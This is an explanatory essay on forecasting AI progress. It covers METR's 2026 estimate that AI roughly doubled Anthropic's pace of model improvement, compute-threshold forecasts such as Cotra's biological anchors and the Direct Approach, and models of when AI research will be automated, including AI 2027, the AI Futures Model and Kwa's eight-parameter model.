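*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The effect shrinks because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. For example, if engineering is two-thirds of research labour, a speed-up of 1.6 raises total labour by a factor of 1.37. Raising 1.37 to the power of 0.55, Greenblatt's exponent, gives a speed-up of 1.19 in software progress. If software provides 80% of all progress and the rest continues at the same rate, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.19, or 1.15.

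The same steps, with compute unchanged, convert any claimed uplift into a pace of progress.

| Research uplift | Pace of software progress | Pace of capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Doubling the pace of capability growth would take an uplift of between four and five.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in which programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, even though they felt faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about 2026, but people may still overestimate their gains. A later METR survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, found that the median worker thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the true gain is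 so large.

Records of output avoid this bias but need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but cautioned that this overstates the productivity gain. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) used several standard economic models to estimate the uplift this figure implies, assuming that code is as useful per line and no more verbose than it was before 2025. In all of the models, coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x. The note presents this as Kwa's opinion, with which others at METR disagree.

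A simple model of this type makes output proportional to code^a × (other work)^(1−a), where a is the importance of coding. If other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output when a is one half and twice the output when a is one third. The result depends heavily on Kwa's assumption about quality. If the average line were worth half as much, the same two cases would give 2 and 1.6. The extra lines probably are worth less on average, because agents can produce code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing.

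### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Benchmark scores from inside a company measure the last of the three quantities more directly. METR had access to such scores at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, the history of Anthropic's efficiency gains and scores for unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

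METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means that the year since October 2025 produced about two years of progress at the earlier pace. Overall, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval because the index may be misleading, and METR's staff disagreed about the evidence.

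Much of the case for an acceleration comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Anthropic's published estimate, in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. As thezvi concedes, one could argue from released models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The later models make that argument harder to defend because they continue the steep rise after the jump, though they cover only a few months.

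According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 that it got with models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The comparison matters for forecasting the industry's frontier because the frontier can stay on its old trend while one company catches up.

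### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. The factor of 1.9, however, is an average over the preceding year, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

Mythos Preview is an example of progress with causes other than AI speeding up AI research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement that its staff made the advances behind the model without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. According to the article, larger training runs probably contributed too. This is compatible with METR's confidence that training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR claims that compute did not grow faster than before, and steady growth can still produce an occasional large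 model.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier rate. This requires a research uplift of about 3.5, using the conversion above. If AI accounts for less than half of the increase, as Tadepalli argues after allowing for extra research compute, the uplift is below 2.4. Both results are consistent with Kwa's lower bound of two.

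Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A 12-fold uplift would imply progress at more than three times the old pace, above even METR's upper figure. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May it had raised similar objections to an earlier Anthropic survey, adding that the sample was small and that the framing of the questions could have affected the answers.

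Interviewees told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom makes contributions on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. Under these conditions, AI could double the pace of research without contradicting Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining.

In the feedback equation, research input has to multiply by 2^(1/r) for every doubling of efficiency to keep growth steady. If efficiency triples each year, input must grow 2.5-fold a year when r is 1.2 and 3.9-fold when r is 0.8. If experimental compute stays fixed, Greenblatt's exponent implies that labour alone must grow about fivefold a year in the first case and twelvefold in the second. In a self-sustaining loop, all of that growth would have to come from better AI, with no new staff or chips. Uplift that doubled every few months might be enough when r is 1.2, but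 the only direct evidence of such doubling is the polls.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experimental compute or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The finding is weaker evidence for longer forecasts, because a company with a three- or fourfold uplift would notice little difference between a ρ of −0.4, which eventually caps the gain from labour at a factor of 5.7, and a ρ of zero, which sets no cap.

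### Reasons the estimate could be wrong

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. It may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. Because the speed-up is measured against that earlier pace, a baseline 36% higher would lower it from 1.9 to 1.4, METR's figure for all developers.

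It may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, so a one-year average would understate the latest pace. Automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. The index has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work, the opposite of the worry about checkable tasks.

Outsiders have few ways to choose between these possibilities. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report, originally about 100 pages, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to METR, much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Publishing it would have let people who disagree with METR interpret it themselves, although such ambiguous evidence would not have settled the question.

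Anthropic had been more reassuring in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the public risk report, which described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the public report would have given readers too firm an impression that the speed-up was below two. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

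The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to rapid acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Based on METR's report and the policy's text, Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

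The result surprised close observers. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. thezvi changed his own views only slightly, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing something similar for months. However, METR's assessment is not fully independent of the companies' statements, because METR relied on data and explanations from Anthropic.

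Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, adding to the risks that concern METR. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. It would be especially useful for Anthropic to include figures for the growth of experimental compute, because outsiders could use them to test Tadepalli's explanation directly.

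## Models that place the threshold at an amount of compute

Several influential forecasts from 2020 to 2025 estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system and when a developer could afford it. Forecasters could use this approach before they had a long record of benchmark scores to extend. Most of these forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Their predicted dates are now of historical interest, but later models have kept many of their parts.

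### A requirement and a budget

The forecaster estimates a requirement, the training compute that would be enough to reach the capability threshold with the algorithms of a base year. The budget is the effective compute that the best-funded developer can afford. It grows with spending, the number of FLOPs a dollar buys and algorithmic efficiency. The forecast date is the year the budget overtakes the requirement.

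Suppose today's budget is 10²⁷ FLOP and the forecaster's uncertainty about the requirement spans eight powers of ten. According to the table, there is a 10% chance that even 10³⁶ FLOP would not be enough.

| Requirement | Probability | Wait if the budget grows 10-fold a year | Wait if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 10% | 1 year | 3 years |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 20% | 3 years | 8 years |
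| 10³² FLOP | 30% | 5 years | 13 years |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 20% | 7 years | 18 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 10% | 9 years | 23 years |

The median wait is five years with fast growth and 13 years with slow growth. If the two growth rates are equally likely, the chance of crossing the threshold within five years is the average of 60% and 10%, or 35%. Within ten years, it is the average of 90% and 30%, or 60%. Real models average in the same way over thousands of random draws of the requirement and the budget's path.

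If the estimated compute requirement is 100 times too low, the forecast will be two years too early when the compute budget grows quickly and five years too early when it grows slowly. Forecasters can therefore tolerate a very uncertain requirement if the budget is growing quickly.

### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI). The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but the computation that produced it can be counted in very different ways. Cotra used six estimates, called "anchors", and gave each a probability.

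| Anchor | Basis for the requirement | Median with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
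| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from months or years at a time | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | Not estimated | 10% |

Two of the anchors can be calculated with a few multiplications. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it performs 10²⁴ in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI models need far more data than people do (GPT-3 was already trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text). For evolution, she assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at a time for 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system like a small worm's that performs 10⁴ FLOP a second, which gives a total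 of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She then lowered the probability of requirements that companies could already afford, since nobody had yet built such a system. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and partly discounted amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

### The horizon-length parameter

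The three neural-network anchors, which have 65% of the weight, use this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much experience as a person does in one second. P is the model's number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of separate stretches of experience it must learn from. H, the effective horizon length, is how long each stretch must last to show whether a small change to the model has helped.

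Cotra's example is a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. She guessed that it would need 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts it between a bee and a mouse. She also guessed that H would be one hour. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion hours of play. At 3,600 seconds per hour and 10¹¹ FLOP per second, training takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. For a transformative model, her central guesses were 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, which is ten times her estimate for the brain.

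H was her largest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and the compute requirement rises in direct proportion to H. H differs from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a trained model can complete. A model trained with a short horizon can still complete long tasks. For example, OpenAI's program for the game Dota played well after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about 20 minutes.

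Cotra expected a long H because she thought a transformative system would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years. H might be shorter, though, because people can reward a promising first step without waiting for the final result, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

Training would probably mix timescales, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. Suppose the timescales run from one second to 32 years in tenfold steps. The shortest gets a fixed share of the data, the next gets the same share of what remains, and so on. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, which makes the compute requirement about 150,000 times as large. Cotra had little evidence for choosing between such mixtures.

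### When the compute becomes affordable

Cotra projected the compute budget by assuming that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, according to a summary by Epoch AI. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these rates would increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year (1.3 doublings).

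Cotra estimated an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the compute requirement exceeded even the evolution anchor.

Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and her estimate of it was the forecast's largest error. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the actual improvement at about threefold a year, compared with her estimate of roughly 30%.

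### Do the anchors constrain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", which *Biological Anchors* discusses. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. A future design might not even have the properties that Cotra's formula multiplies together.

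Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had already argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful as a bound. If training a huge network by brute force would work, then once somebody can afford it, developers will use either brute force or something cheaper, so new designs can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky answered that brute force might not work at any scale. He suspected that scaling up models of GPT-3's kind would stop producing improvements at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky on this point, although developers have also changed how they train them.

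But an upper bound can't justify a median, because if some routes need less compute, 2052 was too late by an amount that can't be calculated from the anchors. Cotra nevertheless treated it as a rough central estimate because she thought other omissions, such as data shortages and regulatory delays, tended to make the date too early.

A related criticism is that the forecast mostly restates its growth assumptions. At 2.5-fold a year, 30 years of growth would multiply the budget by about 870 billion, which covers 12 of the 13 powers of ten between the lifetime and evolution anchors and puts almost any finite requirement within reach this century. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also finds that using only the medium-horizon anchor would barely have changed the estimates, since the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. The brain comparison mattered because it put the centre of the distribution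 near 10³⁴ FLOP, while the evolution and genome anchors mainly widened the distribution.

### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) bases its estimate on the Chinchilla loss formula instead of biology. It estimates how much training compute a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its work from a person's, even after reading a great deal of it. A model that could write several scientific papers that an expert couldn't tell from a person's could presumably do much of a scientist's work.

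A model's excess loss above the formula's floor, L − E, is the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets for telling the model from a person. In simplified form,

tokens needed = slowdown × ln(odds) ÷ (L − E)

The odds express how sure the judge must be. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* explains that halving the excess loss doubles the text the judge needs. The slowdown factor accounts for human judges, who miss most of the statistical clues and so need more text than an ideal judge.

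Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.25, so an ideal judge would need only about 19 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. A human judge would need about 1,000 tokens with a slowdown of 53, the median in Epoch AI's interactive version of the model.

Epoch AI assumed that a transformative model would have to fool the judge for somewhere between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range on a log scale is about 21,000, or nearly four average scientific papers. The excess loss would then have to fall to about 0.012. These are the requirements for that case:

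| Assumption | Training compute needed |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, ideal judge | 4 × 10⁴³ FLOP |
| Chinchilla formula, slowdown of 10 | 10³⁷ FLOP |
| Chinchilla formula, slowdown of 53 | 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Chinchilla formula, slowdown of 290 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, slowdown of 53 | 10³⁰ FLOP |

Loss falls so slowly with compute that a modest change in the judge's skill changes the compute requirement by several powers of ten. Epoch AI put a 70% chance on a slowdown factor between about 10 and 290, and that range alone spans more than nine powers of ten in required compute. It took these values from an internal poll and called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model. The Direct Approach therefore replaced guesses about brains with guesses about judges, and its requirement was hardly more certain than Cotra's.

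Measuring a model's loss wouldn't show whether it had reached the target either, because the target is only 0.012 above the floor and the refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03.

This requirement is also an upper bound, because a system could do excellent research without imitating a human researcher. Epoch AI therefore moved every requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. It kept five-sevenths of the distance on a log scale, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. Epoch AI also lowered the probability it gave to small requirements, since runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

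The model projected compute budgets much as Cotra's did, with limits on algorithmic progress and on the share of world output spent on one training run. In May 2023, its default settings gave a median of 2036. After Epoch AI revised the growth rates for investment and algorithms, among other changes, the median became 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI presented these figures as trend extrapolations rather than as its staff's overall view.

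### Davidson's gap between partial and full automation

Cotra's report and the Direct Approach each use a single threshold, so AI has no effect on the forecast until it becomes transformative. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) added intermediate stages. It built on Cotra's report but defined the end point as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

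His central guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. The model interpolates the requirements for shares between 20% and 100%. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms, makes the economy larger, and attracts more investment because it is more useful. All of these increase the budget, which leads to more automation.

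A simplified version shows how much this feedback can shorten the time to full automation. Suppose full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP, automating 20% of the work requires 10³², and each further tenfold increase automates another 20%. Without feedback, a budget that grows tenfold a year takes four years to go from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP. If people move to the tasks AI can't yet do, progress is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20% of the work, and 1.67, 2.5 and 5 times as fast at 40%, 60% and 80%. The four tenfold increases then take 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 years, or two years in total.

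If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a smaller gap makes full automation arrive later, because AI has less time to help. With a gap of only 100, AI doesn't reach 20% until 10³⁴ FLOP. Starting again from 10³², the budget takes two years to reach that level without help from AI, and the remaining steps take one year. The transition is twice as fast, but full automation arrives a year later. A company planning for the transition would therefore have less time between the first large effects and full automation.

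The example ignores scarce chips and ideas that get harder to find, so r, the returns to research, could shorten or lengthen these times. In Davidson's best guess, going from 20% to 100% took about three years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that his model moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and that John Crox got 2030 when he reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's newer growth rates.

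The 10,000-fold gap is harder to defend than the feedback. No system had automated 20% of cognitive work, so Davidson could not measure either end of the gap.

### What GATE's economic layer adds

Davidson considered it a significant weakness that his model didn't derive investment from what companies could expect to earn. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) does so by joining a compute-based model of AI to a model of the whole economy. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, and automation raises output. That output then goes to consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research in the proportions that give people the most valuable consumption over time.

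This leads to enormous investment because automating even a small share of labour would be worth trillions of dollars a year. Epoch AI puts the world economy at about $117 trillion for 2023. If half of that pays for labour and AI could do a tenth of the work, that work would be worth almost $6 trillion a year. Spending $1 trillion on chips to bring that forward by even one year could then pay off. This reasoning produces results such as the $25 trillion of immediate investment that Epoch AI itself found dubious, but real investors don't know whether the next generation of models will do the work.

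GATE can represent some of this caution through adjustment costs, which make rapid investment more expensive. It can also show effects on wages and growth, which the earlier models mostly left out, and how investment would change if a policy raised the price of compute. The economic layer makes the budget more realistic, but the forecaster still has to supply the amount of compute required for full automation.

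### Why benchmark scales took over

Forecasters still make compute-based forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of these forecasts had moved into the 2030s by early 2026. But as AI systems became more capable, forecasters could measure their abilities directly and no longer had to guess, by analogy with a brain, how much compute those abilities would need.

Benchmark thresholds are also uncertain, but their range covers much less time. Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is about 13 years of growth at tenfold a year. If full automation of coding needs a time horizon somewhere between one work-month and three work-years, the range is just over five doublings, or about 21 months at four months per doubling.

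New models also provide more information about a benchmark threshold than about a compute threshold. Each release shows how far the best system has come on the benchmark, whereas a training run that falls short of transformative AI shows only that its amount of compute wasn't enough. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 would be equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, which is evidence against that anchor but little evidence against the other five.

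Training compute has also become a poorer guide to what the best models can do, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. A requirement stated only in pretraining FLOP would miss the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning unless the forecaster counted them as algorithmic progress.

Later models have kept this design's projection of available compute more often than its estimate of the compute required. Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown model still multiplies training compute by an algorithmic factor. The AI Futures Project combines effective compute with Davidson's feedback from partial automation, but it uses METR's time horizon to locate the threshold.

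## Models that place the threshold at automation of AI research

An AI that could do the work of the people who build AI would speed up progress towards every later threshold, so forecasters are particularly interested in when it will arrive. The AI Futures Project has published two models to forecast this, and Thomas Kwa of METR has published a much simpler one. In all three, as in Davidson's model, partial automation speeds up research.

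### AI 2027 and its critics

In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over coding at a leading company and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group based the dates partly on a separate timelines model, whose threshold was the "superhuman coder", an AI that could do as much as a coding staff 30 times the size of the company's, with everyone as good as the company's best coder and working 30 times as fast.

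One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length its authors thought necessary, while allowing for AI's growing help with research. Eli Lifland, a co-author, put a 45% chance on the horizon growing superexponentially even without that help. With the other parameters at their medians, the model gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth.

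A critic who writes as titotal objected that no data supported the accelerating curve and that the choice of formula was arbitrary. A date taken from such a curve also depends much more on the assumed curvature than on what AI can do now. In the work-year example, where the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the wait from a 16-hour horizon is 21 months. If today's best models could manage only one-minute tasks, the wait would be 33 months, and from a twentieth of a second it would be 38. At a steady four months per doubling, the three waits would be 28, 68 and 108 months.

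Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author. He agreed that the choice of formula was fairly arbitrary, dropped one of the arguments for acceleration, and admitted that a graph they had shared misrepresented the model's typical run. He also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But he defended acceleration itself, arguing that going from tasks that take 100 years to tasks that take 1,000 years probably requires less new ability than going from one day to ten. He added that a forecaster can't include every important factor and also have good data on each. By then, revised versions of the model had median arrival dates for superhuman coders of 2029 and 2030, though the probability of their arrival by the end of 2027 was still roughly 25% to 40%.

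The argument about very long tasks is reasonable, but it does little to establish how quickly doubling times shorten as tasks grow from a day to a few months long, the range that matters most for the forecast. If a forecaster chooses both the curve and its steepness by intuition, the forecast date also depends mostly on intuition.

### From inputs to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has 33 parameters and replaced the old model in December. The forecaster supplies the leading company's future compute and number of human researchers, which determine how many experiments the company can run. The experiments improve its software, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute.

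The model then estimates how much effective compute would be enough to automate coding. It fits METR's 80% time horizon to the effective compute of past models and extends the relationship to a horizon that the forecaster considers long enough. In the model, the company then has an Automated Coder, defined as an AI that, running on 5% of the company's compute, would get as much coding done without people as the human coders would without AI.

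AI also speeds up coding before this point. The share of coding it can do follows an S-curve, whose ceiling is set at 105% because a curve with a ceiling of 100% would never reach full automation. Experiments also need chips, which limits the benefit of faster coding. The median value of ρ, which describes how easily labour can replace compute, is −0.15. At that value, with equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labour would raise research input about a hundredfold at most.

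| Part of the model | Basis for its value |
|---|---|
| Recent growth of the time horizon | METR's measurements |
| Future compute and staff | Projections in which growth slows |
| Whether horizon doublings get easier | Judgement, based on a theoretical argument |
| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder | Judgement |
| Speed of improvement in AI's research judgement | How quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures |

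The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Anyone can change the parameters on the model's website.

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the accelerating version of the old model. About two of those years come from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, software efficiency would also permanently grow twice as fast, which ignores that ideas get harder to find. A bug further exaggerated the help from intermediate systems. titotal had criticised this part of the old model too, but Lifland thought its results were reasonable at the time.

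Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for about another year, and so does counting the compute that experiments need. Updated parameter estimates, which reflect slower progress than expected on the 80% time horizon among other changes, account for the remaining year. Corrections to the model changed the authors' forecasts more than new evidence about AI did.

### Research taste and the feedback stage

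An Automated Coder can implement experiments, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth running. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, which also includes setting research directions and learning from the results. In the model, research progress depends on the number of experiments and how much the company gains from each.

A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI matches the research taste of the company's best human researcher. The model measures taste in standard deviations. A researcher three standard deviations above the median gets about 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. By the same formula, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get 3.7³, or about 50 times as much. Nobody can check this, because no human researcher is near that level.

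After full automation, improvements in AI's research taste may be enough to keep progress accelerating without extra compute or better coding. This depends on how much more a better researcher gets out of each experiment, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the median case, progress doesn't keep accelerating, because each doubling of research uplift takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 model, where each took about 30% less time than the last.

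If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months at the AI 2027 rate and 13 years at the new median. The simulated results differ less because they include growth in compute. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three years.

Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his overall forecast. The model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making chips, and the possibility that a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

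### Twenty-one years from one parameter

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Kwa reports that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon needs less effective compute than the one before. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate this parameter precisely.

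Kokotajlo had run a similar test in December. With his other parameters unchanged, replacing the accelerating curve with an exponential moved his forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. Fitting the trend to recent years therefore removed four of the five years of delay.

The paper defends the accelerating curve by arguing that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite on some finite date, which can't happen with exponential growth. The argument is sound if one accepts the premise, but it doesn't require the acceleration to begin before the Automated Coder. The horizon could grow exponentially up to tasks of several years and only then grow faster, in which case the exponential would give the better date.

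Kokotajlo did not treat the recent speed-up in METR's trend as strong evidence for superexponential growth. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where nobody expects such growth. He thought the one-off expansion of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Kwa's own model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. It predicts the share of AI research that AI can do, which he calls f. The first equation gives the growth of software efficiency, S:

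growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. The constants α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets twice as many people when f is 50% and 100 times as many when f is 99%. But with α at 0.21, the middle of Kwa's assumptions, 100 times as much labour makes progress only 2.6 times as fast.

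The second equation turns capability back into automation:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

C × S is effective compute, σ is the S-curve used for benchmark scores, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the research. The constant v sets how quickly automation rises as capability grows. Kwa guessed that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2. The table shows what that range implies if effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, the product of his starting rates of fivefold for software and 2.6-fold for compute.

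| 1/v | Growth in effective compute to go from 50% to 73% automation | From 50% to 99% | Time to go from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 1,000 times | 2.7 years |
| 2.85 | 17 times | 490,000 times | 5.1 years |
| 4.2 | 67 times | 240 million times | 7.5 years |

Kwa assumed that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026. The full model also lets research speed up with automation and slow down as ideas get harder to find and compute grows more slowly. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032, though the note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032. In the middle row, lowering this demanding threshold to 95% would shorten the wait after 50% automation from 5.1 years to 3.3.

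Kwa's model leaves out several things that would make its forecast earlier: superexponential growth in capability, research taste as a separate factor, full automation, and the possibility of AI making up for slow human work on one task by doing more of another. However, it lets extra compute replace labour without limit, which makes the date earlier than it would be under the AI Futures Model's assumption. Like that model, it leaves out AI's effect on the wider economy.

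Even with these restrictions, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations. Much of this increase comes from Kwa's assumption that compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then roughly doubles each year for some time. With middle values for the parameters, the extra compute alone would raise research output about a hundredfold by 2035. The result supports Kwa's view that AI could transform research without superhuman taste, but only if companies can keep buying chips at this rate.

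Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. In his sensitivity tests, a later date required both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

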